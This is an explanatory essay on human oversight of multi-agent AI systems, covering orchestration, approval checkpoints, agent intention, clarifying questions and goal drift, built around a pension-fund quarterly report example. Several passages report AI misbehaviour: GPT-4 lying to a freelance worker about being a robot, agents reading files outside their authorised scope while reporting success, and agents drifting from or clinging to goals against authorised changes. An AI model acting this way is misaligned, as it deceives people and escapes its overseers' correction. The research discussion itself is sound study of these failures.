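# The role of human oversight in multi-agent AI systems

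## What is orchestration, and where can a person stand in it?

A multi-agent AI system is a group of AI agents that work on the same task, or on connected tasks, and pass information to one another. Orchestration is the work of dividing tasks among the agents, keeping track of progress and deciding when the work is done. A person or another AI agent can do it. Using an AI agent raises the question of how much human oversight the group still needs. Human oversight means a person's ability to understand, direct, correct and stop what the agents do.

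An agent is a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text) that plans and acts through tools to pursue a goal someone has given it. The tools are ordinary software that the model can operate, such as a web search, a database query or an email program. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), a post about the research feature of the company's Claude models, describes agents as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop". Unlike a chatbot that answers once, an agent repeatedly picks a tool, reads the result and uses it to choose the next step, until it judges that the goal has been met.

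An agent's action-space is easily confused with its autonomy. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), distinguishes action-space (which systems the agent can reach, and whether it can only read them or also change them) from autonomy (how far it decides for itself what to do next). An agent that follows a fixed script for making payments has very little autonomy but can still lose a lot of money.

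An orchestrator is a person or AI agent that splits a goal into tasks, assigns them, tracks progress, settles conflicts and accepts results. A worker agent carries out a task that an orchestrator has assigned. The same language model can fill either role, since the difference lies in its instructions and tools. Some multi-agent systems have no orchestrator while they run. IMDA describes sequential systems, in which each agent's output feeds the next, and swarms, in which agents work at the same time and hand over to one another as needed. In a sequential system, the designer does much of the orchestration in advance.

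### The quarterly report

*Orchestrating Human-AI Teams* (Masters, Vellanki and colleagues, 2025) proposes an AI orchestrator that manages whole projects. The paper illustrates this work with a request to write an updated quarterly report for the client. Suppose the client is a pension fund, an investment firm manages the fund's money, and an account manager at the firm types the request to an AI orchestrator.

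The account manager's one line of text leaves almost everything open. *OrchVis* (Zhou, 2025), a design for supervising groups of agents on a screen, distinguishes a goal, which is a state of affairs that should hold at the end, from a task, which is a procedure that might bring it about. Here the goal is roughly that the fund's trustees have, by the due date, a correct and usable account of how their money did over the quarter. The account manager typed none of that, so the orchestrator has to work it out from the client's file and last quarter's report. In Zhou's design, the orchestrator then shows the person its reading of the goal, which they can edit before any work starts.

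Next the orchestrator splits the goal into tasks and records which of them need the output of others:

1. Collect the quarter's transactions and valuations.
2. Calculate the fund's return and compare it with the benchmark, the market index against which client and firm have agreed to measure it (needs 1).
3. List the holdings in an appendix (needs 1).
4. Write a commentary on the markets.
5. Customise the report: put the text together in the client's format and add a cover letter (needs 2 and 4).
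6. Email the report to the trustees (needs 3 and 5).

This is a task graph, with the tasks as points and the dependencies as arrows between them. Tasks 1 and 4 can start at once with different workers. No chain of arrows may lead back to its start, because then none of the tasks on it could ever start. Engineers therefore call the structure a directed acyclic graph.

*Decoupled Multi-Agent Orchestration* (2026) divides planning into three decisions: how to split the work, how workers should carry out each task (one alone, several in debate, or one reviewing another), and which workers should do it. Each worker then needs instructions, and these can easily be too vague, as "Customise the report for the client" would be. Anthropic found that a worker needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear limits to its task. When the company's lead agent sent out instructions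 as short as "research the semiconductor shortage", one worker explored the car-chip crisis of 2021 while two others duplicated each other's work on the supply chains of 2025.

While the workers run, the orchestrator watches for their results. At each decision point, the one in *HTN-Orchestrate* (2026) can send out workers, wait, or finish. If a worker's report contains a gap or a disputed claim, the orchestrator can send another worker to look into that point. By contrast, as of June 2025 Anthropic's lead agent waited for each batch of workers to finish and could not steer them in the meantime.

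In Masters and colleagues' example, the client customisation task fails its check and the orchestrator stops the run. Suppose it fails because two workers used different benchmarks. The fund returned 2.1% over the quarter. The worker on task 2 compared that with the benchmark in the client's current file, which rose 2.6%, and reported that the fund had trailed by half a percentage point. The worker on task 5 reused last quarter's cover letter, which still had the client's old benchmark. That index rose only 1.8%, so the worker wrote that the fund had beaten its benchmark by 0.3 points. The draft now contradicts itself on the number the trustees will look for first.

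Software can catch this if someone has turned the goal into conditions that a program can test. Zhou's design does so, with hard constraints, which must hold, and soft ones, which are preferences. A checking program computes a score for each part of the goal:

$$S = \frac{\text{hard constraints satisfied}}{\text{all hard constraints}} + \lambda \times \frac{\text{soft constraints satisfied}}{\text{all soft constraints}}$$

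The factor λ sets how much the preferences count. Say the cover letter and report have four hard constraints, one of them that the benchmark matches the client's file, and two soft ones, on length and chart style, and let λ be 0.5. The draft with the wrong benchmark meets three hard constraints and both soft ones and scores 0.75 + 0.5 = 1.25. A correct draft that is too long and has ugly charts scores 1 + 0 = 1. The wrong report wins, which is presumably why the checking program also gives a plain yes or no on whether the agents have achieved the goal. (Zhou left tests with users to later work, so *OrchVis* is evidence of how such a system can work and not of how well it does.)

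The orchestrator then replans. The one that Masters and colleagues describe can inspect a task's logs and output. It can also add, remove or split tasks, change the dependencies, reassign work and send messages to workers. The simplest repair is to return task 5 to its worker with an instruction to use the benchmark on file. But if the file also shows that the trustees changed benchmarks halfway through the quarter, both workers' choices are defensible. The orchestrator can then add a task to find the trustees' letter about the change, choose one index, print both, or ask the account manager. Under Zhou's design, it pauses only the branches that the conflict affects, so work on the appendix continues while the email waits.

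### Who decides what

Running the agents for the quarterly report took at least seven separate decisions, and a person can make some of them without making the rest. Four arrangements cover most cases.

With a human orchestrator, the account manager splits up the work, briefs the worker agents and reads what they send back. With a human in the loop, an AI orchestrator coordinates the agents, but work stops at set points, called checkpoints, until a person approves it. Between checkpoints, an agent may also escalate, handing a decision to a person because it is uncertain or lacks the authority. With a human on the loop, the agents proceed on their own while a person watches and may step in. With no human, nobody watches during the run, though someone may read the logs later.

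| Decision | Human orchestrator | Human in the loop | Human on the loop | No human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the goal (what the report is for) | Account manager | Account manager | Account manager | Whoever wrote the standing instruction |
| Approving the plan (the task graph) | Account manager, who also draws it up | Account manager, on the AI orchestrator's proposal | AI orchestrator; the account manager can object | AI orchestrator |
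| Assigning tasks | Account manager | AI orchestrator | AI orchestrator | AI orchestrator |
| Monitoring | Account manager | AI orchestrator, which reports at checkpoints | AI orchestrator, with the account manager watching | AI orchestrator |
| Settling conflicts (which benchmark) | Account manager | AI orchestrator, or the account manager if it escalates | AI orchestrator, unless the account manager steps in | AI orchestrator |
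| Taking irreversible actions (the email) | Account manager | AI orchestrator, once the account manager approves | AI orchestrator, unless the account manager stops it in time | AI orchestrator |
| Accepting the result (calling the report finished) | Account manager | Account manager | AI orchestrator; the account manager can overrule it | AI orchestrator |

Real systems don't fit neatly into these columns, and people use the terms differently. Mondaq reports that at a London conference in September 2026, Sagar Shah of the consultancy McKinsey used "human in command" for an arrangement where agents may prepare work but take no binding action without a person's sign-off. He reserved "in the loop" for a person who can redirect an agent while it works. Many engineers would call both of these people in the loop. IMDA has four levels, from a person who approves every action to one who only observes.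 Three of the levels involve some approval, so those three differ mainly in the number of checkpoints.

Where designers put the checkpoints has large effects. IMDA recommends them for high-stakes decisions, unusual behaviour by an agent, and irreversible actions such as permanently deleting data, making payments and sending communications. The email to the trustees is one such communication. IMDA also advises that the system refuse an action by default when the person who would approve it can't be reached. A single approval can also cover later actions. In CodeBuddy, a coding system that the Chinese company Tencent built for its engineers, reading a file needs no approval, an approval to edit files lasts for the session, and an approval to run a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system) can be permanent for a project. After giving a permanent approval, the engineer is closer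 to being on the loop for that kind of command, although CodeBuddy asks again if a later one looks suspicious.

A person can approve a plan only if they can see it. *Design and Implementation of Agentic Orchestrations and Orchestration of Agents* (2026) includes in its formal definition a measure of how much of the coordinating logic is in an explicit process description and how much is hidden inside the model. If the plan is hidden, the account manager cannot do what the second row of the table describes, whatever the arrangement is called. The definition also separates implicit human involvement, in which people monitor and provide input, from explicit involvement, in which the process calls on a person as it would call on an agent.

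Designers disagree about the role such a call gives the person. In *SPOQ* (2026), a system for software projects, the human specialist drafts the large units of work with suggestions from a language model and validates them before execution. After that, agents can pause to ask about ambiguous requirements, conflicting dependencies or decisions with significant consequences. The paper describes the person as a high-value agent inside the system, not a supervisor on the sidelines. Zhou had already rejected treating the human as one more agent, and wants the person to lead from a higher level and leave the procedural detail to an AI orchestrator.

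*LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems*, a survey by Zou, Huang and colleagues (2025), sorts human feedback by whether it comes before, during or after a run. Feedback before a run can prevent serious errors but takes effort from the person. Feedback during a run can still change the outcome if the system notifies the person in time. Feedback after a run can improve only the next one and cannot undo actions such as sending an email.

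### The dispute

Hardly anyone disputes that people should set the goal. The dispute is over who should coordinate the work that follows. One side holds that people must do it because agents lack intent (having purposes of one's own and understanding what other people want), originality (seeing something worth doing that nobody asked for) and context-sensitive judgement (knowing what to do when the instructions do not fit the case). Alenezi (2026), in *Rethinking Software Engineering for Agentic AI Systems*, counts orchestration among the core skills of the human engineer, who supplies context that AI systems "inherently lack", from the meaning of business rules to the right tolerance for risk. *Dream machine* (2026), on creative work, has a person define the brief, divide the work between people and agents, and give the whole a single voice. The other side holds that coordination is work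 like any other, and that agents can do it better and faster once people have said what they want. *The Headless Firm* (2026) describes agents that turn vague requests into workable plans by asking questions, which reduces the effort people spend on coordination. In *Human Tool* (2026), the AI leads the orchestration and calls on people when it needs their judgement, within limits they have consented to. For the pension fund's report, the first side would have the account manager choose the benchmark as part of running the job, while the second would have the account manager weigh in only if the orchestrator asked.

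## Do agents have intentions, and can they work out ours?

The claim that agents lack intent can mean that they have no intentions, that they pursue only goals someone else gave them, or that they misread what their users want. These claims need different evidence, because an agent could send the pension fund's trustees a report they can't use, or get the report right every time, whether or not it has intentions.

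### Does an orchestrator intend anything?

Much AI research on intention starts from the work of the philosopher Michael Bratman. Bratman (1987) treats intentions as elements of plans that a person has only partly worked out. He writes in *Two Faces of Intention* that "we are planning creatures". People can't deliberate at every moment, so they settle some questions early and leave the details for later. Intentions differ from desires because they settle such questions. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), a theoretical paper on AI agents, describes intentions as "commitments to courses of action", while desires only describe states that an agent may prefer.

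Someone may want both to spend May in Lisbon and to finish a project at home that month. If they intend to go to Lisbon, they have settled the question. They don't reopen it without a new reason, they look for flights, and they turn down a meeting that would clash. They can also sublet their flat now, because they can rely on being away. *Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously, or "Intending" to Improve Cognitive Systems* (2022) describes this last role of intention as coordinating with one's future self.

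An orchestrator that spends six hours on the quarterly report fits much of Bratman's account of intention. Its task graph is a partial plan, which settles which agent calculates the return but leaves the wording of the commentary open. When the draft fails its check, the orchestrator looks for a way to repair it and doesn't reconsider whether the client needs a report. The weak point is stability, because a language model carries nothing from one step to the next except what the surrounding software keeps and feeds back to it. The commitment lasts only as long as the plan stays in the model's context and the model acts on it. On this account, it makes more sense to attribute the intention to the whole system, including the plan file, than to the model alone.

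Some researchers look for the commitment inside the model. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) reports that a model's internal encoding of a goal, when injected into a separate run with a different request, can reveal actions the model will take later. This suggests that the model represents the goal internally, but not that it resists reconsidering the goal, which is what Bratman means by commitment. Sceptics hold that a system that has learned only to predict the next word is a sophisticated auto-complete and intends nothing by what it writes. *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022) replies that models with many layers probably do plan, but implicitly and less well than people.

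The philosopher Daniel Dennett would judge whether a system has intentions by its behaviour, without looking inside it. An observer who takes what he called the intentional stance treats the system as rational, works out which beliefs and goals it ought to have in its situation, and uses them to predict what it will do. His standard example is a chess computer, whose opponent does best by assuming that it wants to win. For Dennett, a system that this method predicts reliably has beliefs and goals in the full sense. The account manager might predict that the orchestrator will send the cover letter back because it wants the right benchmark and believes the client's file is correct. If such predictions stay accurate for six hours, the orchestrator has intentions on Dennett's view. There is much less reason to say so if the same instruction leads to very different work on each run.

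Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, turned intention into something an experimenter can test. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would no longer need its chosen action once something else guaranteed that outcome. In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car as well. If Bob got the money anyway, he would leave the garage alone, so he intended to get the money. If Alice's car were sure to burn anyway, he would still start the fire, so he did not intend to destroy the car. In a simplified form, the condition is:

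$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] \le \mathbb{E}_{\hat{\pi}}[U_{Y=Y_{\pi}}]$$

Here π is what the agent does, π̂ is an alternative, and U measures how well things go by the agent's own standard. The right-hand side is the value of the alternative when the outcomes Y stay as π would have made them. No smaller set of outcomes may satisfy the condition, which excludes side effects.

Suppose the orchestrator reruns the cover letter to get the right benchmark. The rerun loses 1 point and the right benchmark gains 10, so rerunning scores 9, while leaving the letter alone scores 0. If the right benchmark were guaranteed anyway, leaving the letter alone would score 10, more than the rerun's 9, so the orchestrator intends the right benchmark. The rerun also makes the log longer. If a longer log were guaranteed anyway, leaving the letter alone would still score 0, so the longer log is a side effect.

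Nobody can read such values off a language model, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural test of intention, which is to guarantee the outcome and see whether the agent changes what it does. They told GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, to make the user say "banana", and it hinted at a long yellow fruit. The hints stopped when the user mentioned a banana at the start, but continued when the user mentioned an apple. The paper also applies the test to an agent that other researchers had trained on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When those researchers put the coin directly in front of the agent, it carried on to the end of the level, so getting the coin does not by itself explain where it went.

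The same doubt applies to an orchestrator. One that is trying to inform the trustees may behave exactly like one that is trying to get the checking program's approval, as long as the same actions serve both goals. A supervisor could test this by telling the orchestrator that the program will approve any draft. If the orchestrator then stops comparing the benchmark with the client's file, getting approval was at least part of its reason for making the comparison.

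However, the test can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Ward and colleagues think GPT-4 may not have recognised the instructions until the user named the explosive, whereas a naive reading of the change in behaviour would be that it had intended to teach the user to make explosives. They also say it is unclear how well language models fit their assumption that an agent adapts almost optimally to changes in its environment.

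None of these accounts rules out intentions in an orchestrator merely because it is a machine. A sceptic would have to add a stronger requirement, such as conscious purpose, and show that coordinating a report depends on it.

### Borrowed goals

Another objection is that an agent has intentions only on someone else's behalf. In an early safety test, GPT-4 asked a freelance worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. The worker jokingly asked whether GPT-4 was a robot, and the model wrote in its private reasoning that it should not reveal that it was. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) calls the resulting intention to deceive "wholly determined in context by the human-given goal" of solving the puzzle.

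But a middle manager also pursues other people's goals. The account manager didn't decide that pension funds should get quarterly reports, and nobody thinks this makes them unfit to produce one. Neither Bratman's account nor the test by Ward and colleagues depends on where a goal came from. GPT-4 passed that test even though its banana goal came from a one-line instruction.

The better version of the objection is that a manager weighs the assignment against other purposes, such as keeping the client's trust and staying within the law, and so has reasons to question a bad instruction. Agents have something similar from their training. When a user asked GPT-4 whether to chew aspirin during a suspected heart attack, it told them to call the emergency number and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin. By the behavioural test,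 GPT-4 intended the user to get medical help, a goal that nobody in the conversation had set and that presumably came from OpenAI's training. Testing is needed to find out whether an orchestrator's trained-in goals lead it to object at the right moments.

An agent can therefore act as a coordinator even if its goal came from someone else. But the work can only be as good as the agent's understanding of what that person wanted, and someone has to monitor how it pursues the goal, because it may do things nobody asked for, as GPT-4 did when it lied to the freelancer.

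### What instructions leave out

Instructions are always incomplete, for reasons that economists first worked out for contracts. People can't foresee every situation, writing down the ones they do foresee takes time, and some of what they want is hard to state in terms that anyone could check. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield argued that the goals people give AI systems have the same gaps. They discuss a robot that gets a reward for carrying boxes across a room and knocks over a vase in its way. A human worker whose contract mentioned only boxes would walk around the vase, because law, custom and ordinary decency supply the terms the contract left out. The robot has none of these unless someone builds them in.

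A language model is better placed than that robot because it has read a great deal about vases and what employers expect, but it can't have read everything. Zou and colleagues list things that people still have to supply because agents lack or can't reliably infer them, including login credentials, payment details and constraints. For the quarterly report, these might include a promise the account manager made to the trustees over the phone.

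### When details arrive in pieces

People often give an incomplete request and add details as they go. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested how this affects language models. They split 600 complete instructions into fragments, covering six kinds of task, including writing code, querying databases and solving school mathematics problems. For example, one problem about a boy making snowballs began with the question of how long he needs, and later fragments gave his rate, his target and how fast the snowballs melt. A simulated user revealed at most one fragment per turn. They tested fifteen models and ran each instruction ten times per model in each setting, producing more than 200,000 conversations.

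Every model did worse on every task when the instruction was split across several messages than when it came all at once, and performance fell by 39% on average. Splitting the instruction lost little information, since models that received all the fragments in a single message kept 95% of their original performance. The models' ability fell only modestly, with their best runs (the 90th percentile) 16% worse, but the gap between good and bad runs on the same instruction more than doubled, to about 50 points on a scale of 100. The models tended to guess at missing details, offer a full answer too early and then build on it even after the user had supplied facts that contradicted it. Under Dennett's approach, this kind of unpredictability makes it less useful to credit a system with stable goals.

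GPT-4o scored 93 on four tasks when it got the full instruction and 59 when the details came in pieces. Repeating all earlier details at every turn raised the lower score to 65, and restating everything in one final message raised it to 77, though a real system can't know in advance which message will be the last. If an orchestrator learns something new from the account manager, it would probably do better to give a fresh worker a complete brief than to add a line to the old conversation.

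These results may overstate the problem for current agents. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and the simulated user never corrected a wrong guess, as a real account manager might. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) attributes the problem to a mismatch between how users express themselves and how models interpret them, rather than a lack of capacity. Rewriting the user's messages recovered much of the loss. Training also helps. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) had small models learn from their own answers to instructions given in full, and the models reached 92–100% of their single-message performance. But the paper reports that even leading models still had the gap in May 2026.

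### Do agents ask?

An agent that knows something is missing can ask. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) starts from the idea that a question is worth as much as its answer improves later decisions. In its simplest form:

$$\text{value of asking} = \text{expected loss from guessing} - \text{expected loss after the answer} - \text{cost of asking}$$

Suppose the orchestrator estimates a 30% chance that it has picked the wrong benchmark. Correcting a wrong report would take eight hours, and answering the question would take the account manager 15 minutes. Guessing would lead to an average of 0.3 × 8 = 2.4 hours of corrections, so asking saves 2.15 hours. This calculation depends on how accurately the agent estimates its own uncertainty. If it wrongly puts the chance at 1%, it will expect only about five minutes of corrections and won't ask.

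In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents ask questions and how much asking helps. They removed details from long tasks to make 285 incomplete versions, and gave the agents a tool to question a simulated user who knew the missing details. On 100 tasks that involved a range of software tools, Claude Opus 4.5 had solved every complete version in at least one of three attempts. It solved 47% when details were missing and 78% when it also had the question tool, so asking recovered more than half of the loss.

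How often agents asked questions depended heavily on the model and the task. On software repairs, GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of attempts, and the question tool raised its success from 69% to 91%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. The agents could work out some of the missing details for themselves, so asking less is not always worse. Sonnet solved 79% of the repairs without the tool. GPT-5.2 asked unnecessary questions in 38% of the attempts in which it asked anything.

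How often a model asks questions also depends on the set-up. On simulated office work, Pu and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 asked a question in 87% of attempts, Sonnet 4.5 in 79% and Gemini 3 Flash in 32%. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) reported 52%, 23% and 0% for the same models on incomplete tasks from the same collection. In that study, the first questions also came late, on average 43% of the way through the work for GPT-5.2 and 50% for Sonnet. By then, an orchestrator may have briefed several workers based on a guess.

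What an agent is told about the user also affects how often it asks questions. When Pu and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 that the user was sitting beside it and waiting to help, it asked 266 questions over 300 attempts, and asking improved its results by 26 points. When they told it that the user was a busy executive, it asked 124, and the improvement was 17 points. An account manager who tells an orchestrator not to bother them will get more wrong guesses.

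*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), the most recent of these experiments, shows which gaps agents tend to miss. It uses 48 computer tasks, each with six incomplete versions in which the goal, the context (such as which data to use) or the constraints (such as which files are off limits) are either ambiguous or missing. Five models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, each ran in four harnesses, the software that gives a model its tools and controls what it sees. There were 20,160 runs in total, including some with complete instructions. In those, agents succeeded 76.5% of the time, meaning they finished the task without breaking the original rules.

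| What the instructions lacked | Finished the task | Finished within the rules | Asked a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear goal | 25.9% | 25.0% | 13.2% |
| Any goal | 13.8% | 12.5% | 31.8% |
| Clear context | 30.4% | 27.8% | 11.7% |
| Key context | 21.0% | 19.4% | 15.6% |
| Clear constraints | 72.3% | 33.7% | 5.8% |
| Key constraints | 77.5% | 0.0% | 4.9% |

The zero in the last row is partly a result of the study's design, because Huang and colleagues scored the runs against rules that the agents had never seen. Nobody answered the agents' questions, so an agent that rightly stopped to ask counted as having failed. To correct for this, the researchers estimated the results if every agent that asked had received the complete instructions. Success would have risen from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from zero to 3.2% when constraints were missing.

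The request rates better show which gaps agents notice. An agent can see that it lacks a goal because it doesn't know what to produce, but when a constraint is missing it sees nothing wrong, finishes the job and reports success, sometimes after reading files outside its authorised scope. Vague instructions can also hide a gap. Agents asked less than half as often about an unclear goal as about a missing one, and Pu and colleagues found that phrases like "the file" often led to confident wrong assumptions where an omission might have prompted a question.

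Success on fully specified tasks is a poor guide to success on incomplete ones. GPT-5.6 Sol completed about 84% of the fully specified tasks, among the best of the five models, but averaged only 17% on the incomplete versions. DeepSeek's V4 Flash had the highest average on the incomplete versions, at 25%. Correcting for unanswered questions did not change the models' ranking.

Some of this is a matter of training. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) points out that developers train models mainly to answer, and much less to judge when they need to ask. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found that models told to ask for clarification either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to bring out the missing information. They propose separate training rewards for asking at the right time and for asking something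 useful. Such training should narrow the gap, but it helps least where nothing in the task hints that a rule exists.

### Keeping hold of a goal

An agent that starts with the right goal can still lose it on the way. Researchers call this goal drift. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, studied it in a simulated investment fund. The agent's instructions were to maximise profit, while news and messages from stakeholders pressed it to reduce emissions, and no stock served both aims. The researchers measured drift by where the money went:

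$$\text{drift} = 0.5 - 0.5 \times \frac{\text{money in stocks that fit the goal} - \text{money in stocks that don't}}{\text{total budget}}$$

When the agent invests its whole budget, this is the share of money in the wrong stocks. An agent with 70% in profitable stocks and 30% in green ones scores 0.3.

Over 30 steps under pressure, the older GPT-4o-mini drifted from its goal, while all the newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, showed little or no drift. The researchers then had the newer models take over after GPT-4o-mini had drifted, giving them its record and instructions that still stated the original goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction. The versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Sonnet 4.5 that reason at length before acting usually named the right goal but struggled to return to it. Only GPT-5.1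 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently.

This matters for orchestration because orchestrators and workers constantly read each other's records. A reliable orchestrator that takes over a cheaper, weaker agent's work may also inherit its mistakes. It is unclear how far this effect extends beyond simulated trading. The models are from 2025 or earlier, each condition had ten runs, and a smaller test in a simulated emergency room suggested that the effect depends strongly on the setting.

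Some apparent drift came from unclear instructions. GPT-5-mini recovered fully only when its instructions said it must use the whole budget, including stocks it already held. Without that line, it may not have known that the goal covered existing holdings. Agents can also hold on to a goal for too long. In another test, the researchers replaced the profit goal with the emissions goal after 15 steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, either because they missed the change or gave more weight to their earlier actions. A supervisor needs an agent that keeps its goal when others pressure it but changes the goal when someone with the authority to do so tells it to.

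Drift is hard to catch in progress. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains that it grows out of actions that each look plausible, and that a check at the end may find it only after most of the effort has been wasted. Its remedy is a second agent trained to watch the work and correct it along the way. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) argues that a single drift score mixes up at least two failures. In commitment drift, the goal has dropped out of the text the model is working from. In binding drift, the goal is still there, but the model has lost track of what it refers to. Putting the goal back into the text repairs commitment drift but not binding drift.

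### How the report loses its purpose

The benchmark mix-up in the quarterly report looks like binding drift. The worker writing the cover letter still had the goal of comparing the fund with its benchmark, but it took "its benchmark" to mean the index in last quarter's letter. Checking the index against the client's file catches this error.

A purpose can also disappear without any error that a check would find. Suppose the fund has trailed its benchmark for three quarters, and the trustees will meet in two weeks to decide whether to keep the firm. The account manager wants the report to explain plainly what went wrong, because the trustees said on the phone that they were tired of excuses. None of this is in the client's file, and the account manager types the usual request for an updated quarterly report.

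The orchestrator infers that the trustees need a correct and usable account of the quarter and shows this inference to the account manager, as it would in Zhou's design. The account manager approves it because nothing in it is wrong. But when the orchestrator briefs the worker on the cover letter, it specifies only a format, a length and the right benchmark. The worker takes its tone from last quarter's letter and writes a cheerful page that mentions the shortfall in the fourth paragraph. The checking program approves the letter because the figures are right and it meets every constraint.

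More careful workers would not have fixed this. A worker could have asked the orchestrator what the letter was for, but the orchestrator had been told only that the trustees needed an account of the quarter. It would have had to recognise that this answer was inadequate and ask the account manager, even though nothing seemed to be missing. One more sentence in the original request would have been enough, provided the orchestrator copied it into every brief. Otherwise, the account manager's last chance to catch the problem is to read the letter before the email goes out.

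## Are agents original enough to decide what is worth doing?

The trustees wanted a plain explanation of three bad quarters, but the request only mentioned a quarterly report. An account manager who understood the client might have thought to explain them even without the phone call. Agents supposedly lack this kind of originality.

The philosopher Margaret Boden, in *The Creative Mind*, calls an idea creative if it is new, surprising and valuable. She separates ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that nobody has had before. A pupil who works out alone that the odd numbers add up to squares (1 + 3 = 4, 1 + 3 + 5 = 9) has an idea of the first kind, because the ancient Greeks already knew it. Orchestration mostly needs ideas that are new to whoever has them. For example, many investment firms have written a frank letter after a bad year, and it would still be a good idea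 here. A proof of an open mathematical problem has to pass the harder test of being new to the world, although whoever attempts it doesn't have to find the problem.

Producing ideas is a different job from choosing which problem deserves work. A worker agent that suggests ten ways to explain the shortfall is producing ideas. The orchestrator has to decide whether explaining the shortfall is the job at all, and then which of the ten suggestions deserve a worker's time. Most experiments test only whether agents can produce ideas, because an experimenter who wants to score answers usually has to set the question. So for each result it matters who chose the problem and who judged the outcome.

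### Ideas on paper and ideas carried out

Early evidence seemed to favour the agents. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, asked 49 researchers in natural language processing, the study of software that handles human language, to write one research idea each on one of seven set topics, such as bias and factual accuracy. An agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote ideas on the same topics, and a language model rewrote all the ideas in the same style to hide their source. Then 79 researchers reviewed them blind. They gave the agent's ideas 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84, a difference too large to put down to chance.

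The researchers probably did not submit their best ideas. Thirty-seven of the 49 came up with their idea on the spot, and on average they ranked it only in the top 43% of ideas they had ever worked on. The reviewers also barely agreed with one another. When Si and colleagues split them into two halves and used one half's scores to pick out the best and worst ideas, the other half's scores matched those picks 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

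The same study includes a small test of how well the agent could choose among its own ideas. The agent generated thousands of ideas and ranked them, and one of the researchers picked 49 favourites by hand from the same pool. Only 17 of those were in the agent's own top 49. Reviewers gave the hand-picked ideas an overall score of 5.34, compared with 4.85 for the agent's selection and 4.68 for the human ideas. One person's choices are thin evidence, but they suggest that in 2024 the agent was better at generating ideas than at recognising good ones.

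A follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), checked whether the ideas worked. It randomly assigned each of 43 researchers an anonymous idea from either a person or the agent. Each researcher spent about 100 hours carrying out the idea and wrote a short paper. Another 58 researchers reviewed the papers blind.

| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
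|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell much further than scores for the human ones on every measure. They also ended up lower, but with only 43 projects that final difference could be chance. More importantly for orchestration, scores before the work were mostly poor predictors of scores after it. Among the AI ideas, the ones that had sounded most exciting even tended to excite reviewers less once someone had tried them. An orchestrator has to assign work based only on the earlier impression, but so does a person, and the reviewers who overrated the AI ideas were human.

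### When every agent has the same idea

The agent in the 2024 study wrote 4,000 ideas on each topic, and only about 200 of them were distinct. It had been given the titles of all earlier ideas and told not to repeat them.

Different models also tend to give similar answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) put 100 open-ended requests to 25 models, 50 times each, and used software to score how close the answers were in meaning, with 1 meaning identical. Answers by the same model to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the averages ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Asked for a motto for a self-help page, two versions of the model Qwen both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." The paper warns that combining different models may therefore add less variety than designers expect.

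Researchers disagree about how strong the effect is. Two answers to the same request share a topic and a format, so they will look similar even if their ideas differ. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) looked only at pairs of answers with different ideas, and 20–32% of the pairs still scored above 0.8 for similarity. Pairs in the original data scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so topic and format don't explain all of the similarity. Neither team collected human answers to the same requests, so nobody can say whether models are more alike than people are.

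Schaeffer and colleagues also repeated the best-known example from *Artificial Hivemind*, a request for a metaphor about time. Of 750 answers from 15 newer models, 80.5% compared time to a river. To measure variety, they used the effective number of ideas:

$$N = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right)$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of idea $i$, and ten equally common ideas would give $N = 10$. The time metaphors scored 6.2, partly because some models gave several metaphors in one reply. Among the 617 answers that gave only one, $N$ was 1.9, and 85% used the river. If ten workers each drew an answer from that pool, all ten would get the river about one time in five, since $0.85^{10} \approx 0.2$.

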